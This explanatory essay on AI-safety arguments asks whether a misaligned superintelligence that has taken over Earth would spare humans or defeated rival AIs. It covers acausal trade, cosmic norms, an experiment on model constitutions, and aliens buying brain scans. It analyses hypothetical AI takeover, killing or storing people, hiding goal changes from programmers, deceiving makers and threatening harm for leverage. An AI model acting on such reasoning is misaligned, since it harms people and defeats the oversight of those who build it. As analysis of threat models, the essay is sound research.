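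Enforcement would again rely on a threat, and Soares argues that a good functional reasoner would not yield to threats. By a threat he means a commitment to harm someone to change what they do, when carrying it out would leave you worse off too. Suppose that an AI loses 1 unit by yielding to a threat and 10 by defying it. Yielding loses less in that one case, but if a hundred others learn that threats work on this AI, it loses 100 by yielding to them all. Others have no reason to threaten the AI if they know it never yields.

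The AI can't make an exception for those who are truly determined to punish, because others would then rewrite themselves to be determined and hide the change. Soares says that to sway such an AI, a threatener would have to be willing to carry out the threat knowing it would achieve nothing. He calls his view a fairly strong guess, and it depends on which kinds of agents the AI expects to meet. If no one could gain by imitating a determined punisher, yielding might make sense.

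Not every hostile act is a threat in this sense. An alien AI might attack in self-defense because it considers an AI that destroys young civilizations a dangerous neighbor. The AI on Earth would have to take that danger seriously, but it would have reason to care even without an agreement with the unborn, because the aliens would be reacting to its conduct or character.

It is also hard to specify what the sparing rule protects. Another commenter noted that if an AI interferes with a young civilization, it prevents one future AI but may bring about a different one that would not otherwise exist. Humans might build any of many possible second AIs, and most of these will never exist whatever the first AI does.

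Taken literally, the rule would also forbid an AI on Earth from confining humans, as well as killing them, because people who are kept alive but never allowed to build anything dangerous can't produce a new superintelligence. In Alexander's story, the newcomer appears in its own star system, where an older AI can leave it alone, but a second AI on Earth would appear next to the first one's factories. The first AI might reasonably answer that humans have already produced their superintelligence and that the rule doesn't entitle them to another.

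### Cooperating with those who think alike

Evidential cooperation in large worlds is a form of acausal agreement between agents that will never meet, unlike Alexander's AIs, which expect to meet eventually. According to the Alignment Forum's entry *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Caspar Oesterheld introduced the idea in 2017. The universe may be large enough to contain many agents who reason very much as we do, some of whom want different things. If one of them decides to help the others, that is evidence that the others make the same decision. Each may then do better by giving some weight to what the others want, as Treutlein (2023) explains in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*.

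The idea extends the case of an agent who plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against her psychological twin. *Cooperating with aliens and distant AGIs*, an introduction to the subject, discusses twins who are not quite identical. A copy of you that differs only in the color of its shoes would almost certainly still choose as you do. As the differences grow, your choice is weaker evidence of the other's, but it may still be some evidence. You also don't have to help the same agents that help you. In a circle where each agent can benefit only the next one, they can all end up better off.

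Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* calculates how similar two parties must be for an agreement between them to work. In one example, Alice wants paperclips and lives where a paperclip costs $6 to make and a staple costs $1. Bob lives far away and wants staples, and both products cost him $6. Alice can make six staples for each paperclip she gives up, while Bob has to give up one staple for each paperclip he makes.

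Suppose that following an agreement makes the other party 10 percentage points more likely to follow it too. If Alice and Bob are the only two parties, they can't agree. Alice would give up one paperclip for certain, so she would need Bob to promise her more than ten. Bob would get six staples if Alice followed the agreement, but following it himself raises his expected gain by only 0.6 staples, so he won't promise to give up more than that.

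Now suppose there are vast numbers of Alices and equally many Bobs, and each Alice's choice also makes the other Alices 20 points more likely to choose the same. Her own paperclip hardly matters compared with her effect on everyone else. If each Alice promises one paperclip, the extra cooperation by other Alices loses 0.2 paperclips per Alice. To offset this, each Bob must promise more than two paperclips, since only a tenth of what he promises counts toward the gain. The Bobs gain a tenth of six staples, or 0.6 staples, and lose 0.2 staples for each paperclip they promise, so they will promise up to three. Both sides gain if each Bob promises 2.5 paperclips.

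If both sides are in the same position as regards influence, the condition for an agreement is

*R*² × *G* > 1.

Here *R* is an agent's influence on those with the other goal, divided by its influence on those who share its own. *G* is the product of what each side can give the other per unit it gives up. In the example, *R* is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 and *G* is 6 × 1 = 6, so *R*²*G* is 1.5 and they can agree. With the same *G*, they could not agree if *R* were below about 0.41. Only the ratio of the influences matters, so halving them all would not affect whether they can agree.

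Researchers disagree about how large that ratio is. Chi Nguyen, who co-wrote *Cooperating with aliens and distant AGIs*, thinks it is high enough to make cooperation worthwhile, but the paper takes no position and calls the question highly contested. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, thinks agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. If so, a paperclip AI that decides to cooperate learns mostly that other paperclip AIs are giving up paperclips. DiGiovanni considers this a reason to doubt the argument for cooperation when it is applied to humans and early AIs, and probably to advanced superintelligences as well.

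Favors that take very few resources require less similarity. Suppose that sparing humanity means a paperclip AI makes one fewer paperclip, and that distant AIs value it as much as the resources for a thousand paperclips. Then *G* is 1,000 and *R* only has to exceed about 0.03. But this assumes that distant AIs care a lot about whether one species survives, and that the AI on Earth can guess that they do.

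A defeated rival AI gets less from this kind of cooperation. If many distant AIs share the rival's goal, the winning AI has a reason to promote that goal, but not to keep the rival running. If no one else shares the goal, this cooperation gives the winning AI no reason to do either.

Cooperation can also hurt those left out. Finnveden describes a game in which two players can each pay $1 to give the other $3, but each payment also takes $1 from a third player. If both pay, they gain $2 each and the third loses $2. The third player can pay $1 to give $1 to each of the others, but if all three take part, they gain only $3 in total, which isn't enough to give the first two $2 each and cover the third player's loss. An AI on Earth and its distant partners might similarly cooperate in ways that use up resources people need, and people would have too little to offer to join the agreement.

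### What three kinds of reasoner would do

A causal reasoner ignores correlations with agents it can't affect, though it may still want to become more cooperative. Armstrong notes that a causal agent that expects Newcomb problems would rewrite itself to take only one box, but only when the predictor examines it after the change. By the same logic, a causal AI on Earth would make itself trustworthy before aliens could examine it. It would have no reason to be trustworthy toward a rival that had already lost, unless the aliens would care how it treated that rival.

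An evidential reasoner cooperates when its cooperation is evidence that others behave in ways it wants. It too might redesign itself. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden argues that, if no agent can predict another's choice, the new version would keep helping the agents that the old one was correlated with at the time of the redesign. An AI that redesigned itself while it was still one of several similar AIs on Earth might therefore keep helping the others after it had beaten them. If it waited until it had won, they might get nothing. In Finnveden's analysis, an evidential agent has reason to help those who see their own choices as evidence about what it will do. That reason would not extend to switched-off rivals, which make no choices, or to most people, who don't treat their choices as evidence about a superintelligence.

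Evidential reasoning can also favor ruthlessness. Suppose an evidential AI believes that 60 percent of AIs that delete their defeated rivals go on to win large territories, compared with 30 percent of those that spare them. The reason may be only that ruthless AIs also tend to be better at war. Deleting a harmless rival would then not enlarge the AI's territory, so a causal AI would see no benefit in it. The evidential AI might delete the rival anyway, because doing so would be evidence that it is ruthless and therefore more likely to win a large territory. If it could read its own code, it might already know how ruthless it was. Deleting the rival would then give it no new evidence, and it would no longer have this reason to do so.

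One commenter on Alexander's story went further and proposed that AIs should commit to killing all younger AIs and every civilization that might build one. If every AI did this, any AI still alive would have to be the oldest. Someone replied that an older one might not have arrived yet.

A functional reasoner cooperates in more situations than a causal one, but not out of friendliness. Soares illustrates this with a version of Newcomb's problem in which someone fills the boxes without trying to predict the player's choice. A functional reasoner then takes both boxes, because its choice has no bearing on what they contain. Similarly, it keeps an agreement with aliens only if they would treat an AI that broke such agreements differently.

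| How the AI reasons | Alien AI it has not met | Weaker rival AI on Earth | Humans who might build another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Makes itself trustworthy before aliens can examine it | Deletes the rival unless sparing it brings a later benefit | Prevents a new AI by whichever means leaves it best off |
| Evidential | Cooperates if its choice is strong enough evidence about theirs | May spare or delete it, depending on which is better news | May go either way for the same reason |
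| Functional | Compromises if their policy depends on its own | Keeps a promise it would have made before the contest, if the rival would have done the same | Has little reason to keep a bargain with people who can't tell whether it will |

The weak have little bargaining power under all three theories. The LessWrong entry *Acausal trade* gives as a general condition that the weaker side must be able to do something worthwhile for the stronger. Aliens the AI has not met may satisfy this condition, and so may a rival while the contest is still undecided. Once the AI has won, anything the rival could have done for it is either in the past or in a world that never came about.

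### Should an AI think about aliens at all?

To reach an agreement with an alien AI it has never met, an AI has to imagine that alien AI in some detail. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences*, a page from a website about AI alignment, recommends designing the first advanced AI so that it doesn't think about aliens at all, unless its makers are extremely confident in both its goals and its robustness.

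A sufficiently detailed model of a hostile superintelligence would itself be a hostile superintelligence running on the AI's own computers, and it might escape the part of the AI's mind meant to contain it. Even if the model stayed contained, the AI could conclude that an alien paperclip maximizer would do something terrible unless the AI immediately adopted the goal of making paperclips and hid the change from its programmers. Yudkowsky's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* describes a related danger, in which aliens run so many simulated copies of the AI that it can't tell whether it is one of them.

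Modeling an alien civilization might also create conscious beings inside the model, and the AI could harm them, or end their lives when it finished. In Alexander's story, the new AI estimates a less than 2 percent chance that its model of Older Brother can feel anything, just before Older Brother says it is scared.

Arbital adds that no known task requires an AI with limited duties to think about distant superintelligences. But its designers could find it difficult to prevent this, because a capable AI would naturally wonder why we see no signs of aliens. They would not need to prevent it in an AI too limited to model a dangerous mind.

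Paul Christiano objected that an AI with that much computing power would already be thinking about how to think, so it would need to judge correctly how robust its own mind was. Developers have to solve that problem even if aliens are irrelevant. He also worried that such strange warnings would make AI researchers less willing to listen to more solid ones. Yudkowsky answered that he meant an enormously intelligent AI whose goals lead it to use only a fraction of its intelligence. A hostile mind inside it could be much smaller and still be more dangerous, because it would not limit itself in this way.

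The recommendation is for designers who can still decide what their AI thinks about. A misaligned AI that had taken over Earth could drop the restriction at any time. If the restriction somehow lasted, alien threats could not sway the AI, but the prospect of meeting aliens would also give it no reason to spare people.

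## Could there be cosmic norms that protect creators and weaker rivals?

An agreement usually protects only those who have something to offer, so agreements between superintelligences would do little to protect humans and defeated rivals. Norms can protect even those with nothing to offer. Animals had no part in making the laws against cruelty to them, but people obey those laws, partly because others enforce them. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, suggests that there may be cosmic norms among the most powerful beings anywhere.

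### What is the cosmic host?

The cosmic host is Bostrom's name for the beings whose preferences and agreements dominate the cosmos, including any other universes. It might consist of galaxy-spanning civilizations, superintelligences, gods, or beings who run our world as a computer simulation.

He thinks a host probably exists because there are several ways it could. If we live in a simulation, somebody is running it. If the universe is infinite, it contains infinitely many advanced civilizations, and some physical theories include other universes. He doesn't rely on there being aliens in the part of the universe we can observe, which he says is possible but arguably not likely.

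Bostrom's cosmic host also includes superintelligences that humanity may one day create. A misaligned AI that took over Earth could therefore join the host and help make the norms it was supposed to obey.

Acausal agreements could let the host influence places it can't reach. For example, a civilization in an unreachable galaxy might make some paperclips if it predicts that a paperclip AI on Earth follows the host's norms.

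Simulators would have much more direct power. They could watch the AI delete a rival inside a sealed data center and respond immediately. But Bostrom notes that they might have reasons not to interfere, for instance if the simulation would serve its purpose only when left alone. Nobody knows what simulators would want, and they might be running the simulation to see what ruthless AIs do.

### How norms could form

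The members of the host might be united, indifferent to each other or at war. Bostrom describes several ways they could still come to share norms.

They might converge on similar values because they learn more, or because advanced societies that take advice from AIs end up with similar rules. Bostrom also suggests that nearly all alignment failures, across all civilizations, might produce AIs misaligned in the same direction. The host could then consist mostly of AIs that had escaped their makers' control. It might prefer humanity's AI to be misaligned too, and would have little reason to punish that AI for how it treated people.

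Norms could also grow out of contact, as they do among people and countries. Even enemies may want them, just as two countries at war can both wish that someone strong enough would stop the fighting. But messages would travel too slowly for neighbors to work out rules by trial and error, so they would have to settle on broad policies early.

Members that never meet might coordinate by predicting one another, as in evidential cooperation. A comment on *Acausal normalcy* argues that this implies a single best compromise between everyone's values, because anyone who departs from it misses out on gains. But usually many different compromises waste nothing. For example, an AI that combines the goals of making paperclips and making thumbtacks can favor either product without wasting resources. Each party would therefore still have to guess which compromise the others had chosen.

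### Why would a misaligned AI obey?

An AI has a prudential reason to follow a norm if doing so gets it more of what it wants. Bostrom thinks people would have moral reasons as well. Cosmic norms might be part of morality, or the host might know better than we do what is right. Deferring to others might also be the decent thing to do. For example, if everyone else in a shared sleeping compartment on a train wants the window open, a passenger should leave it open even if they are strong enough to shut it.

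A misaligned AI could agree with all of these moral arguments and still not care. Bostrom expects superintelligences to understand the reasons for following cosmic norms and to act on the prudential ones, but he says they may need moral motives of their own to act on the moral ones.

Some prudential reasons could also fade. Bostrom points out that they may depend on uncertainty, because someone who doesn't know their place in society has reason to want rules that are fair to everyone. An AI that has just taken over Earth already knows that it is the stronger side at home, so it might favor norms that protect weak civilizations from strong ones but not norms that protect the weak within a civilization.

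The host may not demand much on behalf of creators and weaker rivals either. Bostrom suggests that it would probably care less about a new AI's goals than about how cooperative the AI is. Cooperativeness depends partly on whether limited resources would satisfy the AI. Humans are fairly easy to satisfy, since most would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 percent chance of a hundred. An AI that valued each additional galaxy as much as the last would value the two options equally and might make a more troublesome neighbor. But the host could still welcome an AI that wanted only paperclips, as long as it respected its neighbors' borders, whatever it had done to its makers.

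### Who gets a vote?

Bostrom introduced the idea of the host in an earlier draft, *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (2022). He guesses that cosmic norms would require newcomers to be modest and cooperative, and not to harm anything on their own territory that the host is likely to care about. Such a norm would protect humans only if the host cared about them. He also suggests that people might want an AI that cherishes its makers and looks after them in their old age, but he presents this as a trait for people to build into the AI.

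The content of the norms may depend on who helps set them. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom lists several ways the host might distribute votes and warns humanity not to insist on its own favorite. The table shows what four of these could mean on Earth.

| Votes depend on | Humans | Existing rival AI | Rival that humans might still build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of persons | Billions of votes, but the AI could outnumber them with copies of itself | One vote, or more if each copy counts | None yet |
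| Number of civilizations | A share of Earth's one vote, which the AI would probably cast | The same, unless it counts as a civilization of its own | None yet |
| Power | Almost none | Almost none once it has lost | None yet |
| Seniority | More than the AI, if the host counts makers and their AI separately | More or less than the AI, depending on which is older | None yet, and fewer than the AI once it exists |

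Counting civilizations equally would protect a weak newcomer from its older neighbors. But the newcomer from Earth would be the misaligned AI, so the rule could protect it from other civilizations while leaving it free to do as it liked on Earth. Counting persons equally seems better for humans, but it would reward an AI for copying itself, and perhaps for reducing the number of people who could outvote it.

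Norms can protect those who have no vote on them, as they protect infants. In *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*, Bostrom says that powerful individuals and coalitions have more influence over a group's norms, but that a group can still adopt norms that go against their interests. This can happen when a few members adopt a norm and spread it by blaming those who break it, or when a group agrees to help anyone in need and later meets far more needy people than it expected.

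Humans could benefit in either of these ways. But blame would spread slowly between galaxies, and superintelligences would probably foresee what a generous norm might lead to before adopting it.

### Norms that stop at the border

A norm needs several parties who expect each other to follow it and who respond when someone doesn't. If one party can impose a rule with almost no effort, the rule lasts only as long as it suits that party. Humans can't hold an AI that controls Earth to any norm, so equally powerful alien superintelligences would have to do so for them.

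Those equals would have trouble finding out what the AI had done on Earth. When two civilizations meet, each can check what happens near the border, such as whether the other is building weapons there. But Earth would be far out of sight, and the AI could forge evidence of good treatment. Norms about borders would therefore be much easier to enforce than norms about the treatment of makers or defeated rivals. Countries developed norms in a similar order. Until the mid-twentieth century, international law gave foreign diplomats far more protection than it gave a government's own subjects.

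There might still be a simple rule that every civilization could work out for itself. In *Schelling goodness and shared morality as a goal*, Critch (2026) looks for moral answers that beings anywhere would give if they were all trying to give the same answer without communicating. One of his examples is that stealing is bad. He argues that wherever agents persist, others tend to respect the boundary between what belongs to those agents and what doesn't. He thinks this also applies between groups, because groups belong to larger systems that can thrive on trade or be ruined by conflict.

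A commenter objected that a civilization might consist of countless agents all serving one central superintelligence that had conquered its planet. The agents might constantly take resources from each other, because asking permission would waste time. Such a civilization might think stealing was good, or never treat it as a moral question. A misaligned AI that had taken over Earth would be very similar to such a civilization.

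Critch also distinguishes recognizing a norm from following it. In some communities where he grew up, everyone knew the expected answer was that premarital sex was bad, but most people had it anyway. An AI could similarly know that most civilizations would condemn stealing from its makers and still do it.

### What would have to be true?

For cosmic norms to affect what an AI does on Earth, five things have to be true, each of which depends on the ones before it:

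1. Advanced civilizations reason in ways that others can understand and predict.
2. Some of them can coordinate across enormous distances.
3. They have stable preferences about what happens outside their own territory.
4. Those preferences give others a reason to comply.
5. A superintelligence can find out what the preferences are.

If each of the five claims had a 50 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about 3 percent. At 80 percent each, it would be about 33 percent. These numbers are only illustrations, but biology gives some reason to choose low ones. Octopuses and dolphins are clever in ways that suit their own lives, and neither has developed anything like human technology, so alien minds may not resemble ours much either.

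Even 3 percent could matter a great deal to humans, because sparing them might use only a billionth of the AI's resources. But the AI would also need to believe that the norms protected its makers and that someone would enforce them. Some norms might instead harm a rival AI and anyone trying to build one, for example by requiring every civilization to destroy dangerous AIs on its territory.

The norms most likely to appeal to very different civilizations are probably modest, such as avoiding extreme suffering, putting off irreversible acts and cooperating with peers. An AI could follow all of these without giving people or its defeated rival any power, by keeping the people comfortable under guard and storing the rival as a file.

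The AI may also be unable to learn by thought alone whether a host exists. It could work out what many kinds of civilization would want, but it might need to observe some civilizations to know which kinds exist.

### Asking today's models

Researchers can't ask a misaligned superintelligence about cosmic norms, but they can see how present models respond to the idea. *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI* (2026) describes an experiment with constitutions, documents that tell a model which values to follow. ("ECL" is short for evidential cooperation in large worlds.)

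The author began with 37 clauses modeled on an early constitution for Claude, Anthropic's AI. Language models playing six delegates then proposed changes to each clause. According to the project's website, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, five delegates represented philosophical schools, such as Kantian and virtue ethics, and the sixth represented the cosmic host. Another model combined their proposals into two constitutions, one based on a 10 percent chance that the host exists and the other on a 90 percent chance.

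The author then measured how much a constitution changed models' choices in 30 dilemmas. Language models had written the dilemmas, based on science fiction, fantasy and Indigenous myths. In each one, a model could put human welfare first, put preventing suffering first, or follow the host's norms. Most of the models went through the dilemmas three times under each condition.

Without a constitution, Google's Gemini 3 Pro followed the host in 18 percent of its answers, and the tested versions of Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT did so in 11 percent or less. Under the 90 percent constitution, Gemini's figure rose to 35 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 chose human welfare 18 percentage points less often, but it mostly chose preventing suffering instead and followed the host only 4 points more often. Claude Opus 4.6 followed the host 3 points more often, or in about one more dilemma in 30. GPT-5.1 followed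 the host less often than it did without a constitution.

The author also asked the models which answer they cared about least, and nearly all usually picked the host's. Even Gemini 3 Pro did so 53 percent of the time under the 90 percent constitution. In a long debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.1, the author told one copy to be slightly more sympathetic to the host, but it had given in to its critic by about the 24th turn. Gemini was bolder but still defended its most cosmic proposals by saying they would help humanity survive.

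The mention of aliens and simulations, rather than the argument itself, might have changed Gemini's behavior. Another constitution, written to check this, left out aliens, simulations and human welfare, and kept only the idea of choosing policies that similar agents could all adopt. For each constitution, the table shows the percentage-point change in how often three models followed the host, compared with no constitution.

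| Model | 90 percent constitution | Constitution without aliens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | +17 | +25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +12 | +26 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct | +7 | +20 |

The constitution without aliens had a larger effect on all three, which suggests that the reasoning about policies mattered. But it also left out a clause that gave absolute priority to preventing severe suffering, which may explain part of the difference. In a dilemma about trillions of simulated minds in pain, that clause led several models to abandon the host's answer. OLMo's result is especially doubtful because the 90 percent constitution moved the model away from evidential reasoning on a separate set of questions about Newcomb's problem.

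The samples are small, and models wrote most of the test material. The author suggests repeating the experiment with a constitution of the same length whose reasoning has been subtly scrambled. If Gemini still moves just as far toward the host, it probably wasn't following the argument the first time.

Even a much larger study would reveal little about a misaligned superintelligence, because training can easily change a model's stated views. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that the model Kimi K2.6 became 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct after reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in games against its twin. A misaligned AI could also tell its makers whatever they wanted to hear.

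A model's choices are better evidence of its preferences than its stated opinions are. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ask a model how likely various outcomes are and what it would do, then calculate which preferences best explain its decision. But the relevant decisions are those of an AI that has already won control of Earth, and no current model has been in that position.

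A model that cared more about cosmic norms would not necessarily be safer for people. In the author's dilemmas, the host's norms conflicted with human welfare, so whenever a model followed the host, it did not choose the answer that put people first.

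## Would aliens pay for humans or a defeated rival to survive?

If some aliens care about other species, they could offer a paperclip-maximizing AI more paperclips in return for keeping humans alive. Conservation groups sometimes make a similar deal when they pay a landowner to leave a forest standing. The payment is reason enough to accept, even for a landowner who doesn't like trees or worry about what the neighbors think.

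Any sale would probably take place at a distant border with alien territory, hundreds of millions of years after the AI took over Earth. Nobody would pay in advance, so the AI would have to preserve humans or its defeated rival without knowing whether it would ever find a buyer.

### Selling stored minds

Soares thinks an AI might sell humans to aliens, but he doesn't expect it to keep people alive until then. He suggests it might scan everyone's brains, kill them, and save the scans in case it meets aliens who want them. Friendly aliens might buy the scans with paperclips, revive the people, and give them a small part of the aliens' territory. He says humans with a friendly AI might do the same for an alien species if they met the AI that had wiped it out. In the comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he calls such sales plausible, though elsewhere he doubts that they are more likely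 than not.

Soares doesn't regard this as a bargain between people and the AI. People would already have lost their lives and everything they could have reached, and their future would depend on aliens being compassionate and competent. The aliens' influence over the AI would depend on how many paperclips they were willing to give it.

The revived people might not get the future they would have wanted, either. The AI could sell several copies of the same person. A copy might first wake up in an alien zoo billions of years from now, or the aliens might distort its mind before reviving it. Soares expects most versions of this scenario to include a step that most people would call death.

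Scans are much easier to keep than people. If each scan took up a billion gigabytes, DNA could in theory hold all eight billion in less than 20 tons. Scans don't need food, and they can't build a second AI. A commenter on Redwood Research's notes pointed out that they would also suit many kinds of buyer. Aliens who wanted living humans could revive them, and curious aliens could study them. Some aliens might prefer unaltered copies to the descendants of people who had spent millions of years in confinement. The AI would lose only the buyers who insisted on a population that had never stopped living.

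Demand for human minds therefore doesn't protect living humans. A landowner who can sell the seeds may still cut down the forest.

### What keeping people alive would take

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's 2025 notes, thinks living people would be almost as easy to keep. The AI could build factories at full speed until it could make shelters, then hold back its most destructive work while it moved people inside. He estimates that this would probably delay its expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Leaving Earth livable and doing more of the building in space would probably also delay it by less than a year.

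A patient AI would lose very little by waiting that long. If no aliens stood in its way, it could in principle reach galaxies now up to about 16 billion light-years away. Each year of delay brings that limit about one light-year closer, which shrinks the reachable volume by about one part in 5 billion. A month's delay shrinks it by about one part in 60 billion.

This fits Greenblatt's estimate that keeping people alive would take well under a billionth of the AI's eventual resources. Preserving Earth would take more, but probably still less than a billionth. Keeping people only as uploads, which are scans that a computer can run, might take about a trillionth. He later said the gap between uploads and living people was smaller than this suggests, because the AI would also have to round people up to scan them. After the initial delay, even giving humanity a whole star would take far less than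 10⁻²⁰ of the AI's resources.

Greenblatt puts the chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive at about 85 percent. He allows a 20 percent chance that a small motive would not be enough, because the AI might be impatient, be racing other AIs that it couldn't coordinate with, or never act on such a minor goal. That leaves about a 70 percent chance that a small motive exists and is enough. He raises this estimate slightly because the AI might have a much stronger motive, or might not want to expand quickly.

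His estimates of deaths, given a takeover, also include other dangers.

| Cause | Share of people killed, on average | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 30% | 15% |
| A wish to kill people or change them beyond recognition | No average given, but an 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| Taking and holding power, if growth does not cause extinction | 25% | 5% |
| All causes together | About 50% | About 25% |

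Trade with aliens is one of several possible motives behind Greenblatt's 85 percent estimate. The AI might care a little about people. It might also expect a reward from simulators, from distant parties to an acausal agreement, or from humans in other branches of a quantum multiverse. When a commenter asked how much of the 85 percent came from trade of every kind, Greenblatt guessed 60 percent and attributed the rest to the AI's own kindness. He gives no separate figure for trade with aliens that the AI actually meets.

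Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the AI is slightly kind and, independently, a 70 percent chance that somebody will pay. The chance that at least one motive is present is then 85 percent, compared with 50 percent if nobody will pay. Ruling out only the aliens at the border would lower the 85 percent by less, because others might still pay.

Greenblatt became somewhat less optimistic in later comments. He gave industrial growth a 35 percent chance of killing more than half of humanity and a 25 percent chance of causing something like extinction. He still thought acausal trade was 75 percent likely to give the AI enough reason to keep people alive, provided that the AI cared about such trade and nobody offered more for a different outcome. The commenter he was debating would have given trade less than a 1 percent chance of letting people simply live on, if not for doubts about their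 own reasoning.

### Is a billionth a small price?

Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. People spend much more than that on many minor goals, such as protecting the environment or respecting gods they don't think exist. He expects an AI's preferences to be messy too, and sees many ways it might come to care slightly about the civilization that made it.

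One of Greenblatt's critics answered that caring slightly about something is different from giving it a small share of your resources. If the AI can reach a billion galaxies, a billionth of them is still a whole galaxy. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, unless they like variety, rather than spending 1 percent of their fruit budget on apples. An AI with linear returns would likewise use the whole galaxy for what it values most.

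Another critic compared people with the computers that could replace them. If a person needs eight tons of matter to live comfortably, and a kilogram of matter can perform 10³⁵ operations per second, then the matter supporting that person could do as much computing in one second as all of today's computers do in about 3 billion years.

Greenblatt replied that he uses "small motive" to mean a willingness to give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, however much that turns out to be. He thinks most people have this kind of concern for others, since even fairly strict utilitarians probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. But he accepts that an AI that cared only about how matter ends up arranged would have no reason to favor the people who happened to be using some of it.

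The critics' argument is stronger for a pure paperclip maximizer, and Greenblatt's is stronger for an AI whose preferences resemble people's, but nobody knows which kind humanity would build.

An AI with linear returns to resources will not give a galaxy away, but it will sell one for slightly more than a galaxy. If the aliens also have linear returns, they will pay a galaxy for humanity only if they have no better use for that galaxy. The most likely buyers are aliens who set aside part of their wealth for good causes, however rich they become.

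### The price of a living person

Suppose the AI expects to end up with a million galaxies, values each one equally, and sees a 1 percent chance of ever finding an alien buyer. The buyer would have to offer the AI at least 100 times what it gives up, because 99 times out of 100 the AI will get nothing. The table uses Greenblatt's original estimates as round numbers and adds an AI rival left free to act. The rival's one-in-a-thousand chance of taking everything is an invented figure.

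| What the AI keeps | Share of its resources lost | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads | 10⁻¹² | A ten-thousandth of a galaxy |
| Living people | 10⁻⁹ | A tenth of a galaxy |
| A rival that is free to act | 10⁻³ | 100,000 galaxies |

If aliens would pay a tenth of a galaxy for either living people or uploads, their offer would give the AI no reason to keep anyone alive, because the AI would get the same payment for uploads and lose less by keeping them. To protect living people, the aliens would have to pay almost a tenth of a galaxy more for them than for uploads. That difference could be much smaller if Greenblatt is right that living people and uploads are about equally easy to keep.

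Greenblatt expects that most aliens who would pay to save humans would care about what humans want, and many people would regard being scanned against their will as death. His critic thinks this is a lot to expect of aliens, who might treat us more like trees than like dogs. Even kind aliens might not share our idea of a good life. Some might offer people a comfortable zoo, or upload them because uploads could live better on the same resources.

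Aliens who wanted to discourage killing could refuse to buy scans from any AI that had killed its makers, since buying them would reward the killing. But the refusal would protect people only if the AI predicted it before deciding what to do with them. Compassionate aliens might also find it hard to refuse, because that would leave the minds of the dead in storage.

The AI could also satisfy most buyers who insisted on living people by keeping a few thousand and storing everyone else.

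### What else could aliens spend it on?

Soares's main doubt is that humanity would have to compete with everything else aliens might want, such as paying the AI to build giant gold obelisks. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about the billionaire Bernard Arnault in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. If Arnault spent his fortune on random $77 items, he would run out of money before buying three billion of them, and there are far more than three billion things to buy.

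Aliens who love living civilizations could also get more of them by raising new species in their own territory, where they wouldn't have to pay a paperclip AI. Soares thinks friendly civilizations in other universes would mostly do good where it was easiest, and aliens at the border could reason the same way. They would pay for humanity only if it had some special value to them, perhaps because its members had already lived and wanted to go on living.

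However, one generous buyer would be enough. An alien civilization with a million galaxies that spent a millionth of its wealth on rescuing other species could offer a whole galaxy, ten times the payment in the example. If the grabby aliens model is right, there is only about one expanding civilization per million galaxies, so the buyer would have few neighboring AIs with makers to sell.

Some aliens might pay for a less compassionate reason, as a kind of insurance. Civilizations that feared losing control of their AIs could agree that those that kept control would pay to rescue those that didn't. Soares gives an example in which the survivors set aside a millionth of their resources. If one civilization in a thousand survives, and all but a thousandth of what they set aside goes on finding the victims and outbidding others, each victim gets about a trillionth of one civilization's resources.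 By Greenblatt's original estimate, that is just about enough for uploads.

This scheme would depend on an acausal agreement, because most of the civilizations in it would never meet. Soares also worries that civilizations like ours might nearly all fail for the same reasons, leaving few to trade for human survival. The surviving civilizations might not know what humans wanted, and might give people so much freedom and power that many of them came to harm. He expects ordinary kindness to contribute more than insurance.

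Payment could even put people in danger. If the AI knew that aliens cared about humans, it could threaten to hurt people unless the aliens paid more. Greenblatt mentions that such threats could lead to outcomes worse than death. He thinks it unlikely that the highest bidder would want people harmed, but the threats could work on any bidder who would pay to prevent harm.

### Keeping options open

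An AI that has just taken over Earth doesn't know whether it will find a buyer or what one would want. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* argues that humans may have some long-term value to the AI as long as it doesn't destroy them. Chakrabarti adds that the AI will keep learning and may later find a reason to want people around. If it had already destroyed them, restoring them and their ecosystem could take more resources than leaving them alone would have, and the restored people would have less reason to trust it.

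Chakrabarti also asks an AI determined to destroy the biosphere to make sure first that it can restore it. An AI could agree to that and still kill everyone, because brain scans, DNA and detailed records would preserve most of what it might later need. It would lose only what it had failed to record, which is a reason to wait until the records are complete. That might take years or centuries, but hardly hundreds of millions of years.

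People could also be useful as evidence. They are the AI's only example of how evolution produces a species that builds machines, so studying them might help it predict what evolved aliens are like. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* suggests that the AI could trade data about human evolution and culture with aliens, who may want it for the same reason.

In an older online discussion, one writer argued that even an AI that wanted only gold atoms would study its own origins to prepare for meeting aliens. He thought it would be hard to learn everything from human history, even in billions of years. Others doubted that the AI would need living people for this. A single generation might provide enough data, and the AI could run repeated experiments on simulated people, which it couldn't do with history that happened only once. It could also create new life forms to test its theories about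 evolution. If most of the aliens it expected to meet were themselves AIs, it might learn more by studying AIs.

A simulation's accuracy depends on its data, so the AI would have reason to study people carefully before replacing them. But one participant pointed out that being studied doesn't guarantee a long or pleasant life. The AI might keep brains in vats or run short simulations of miserable periods in history. Even these would probably use only a tiny part of its resources, since each further study would teach it less.

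### A defeated rival in storage

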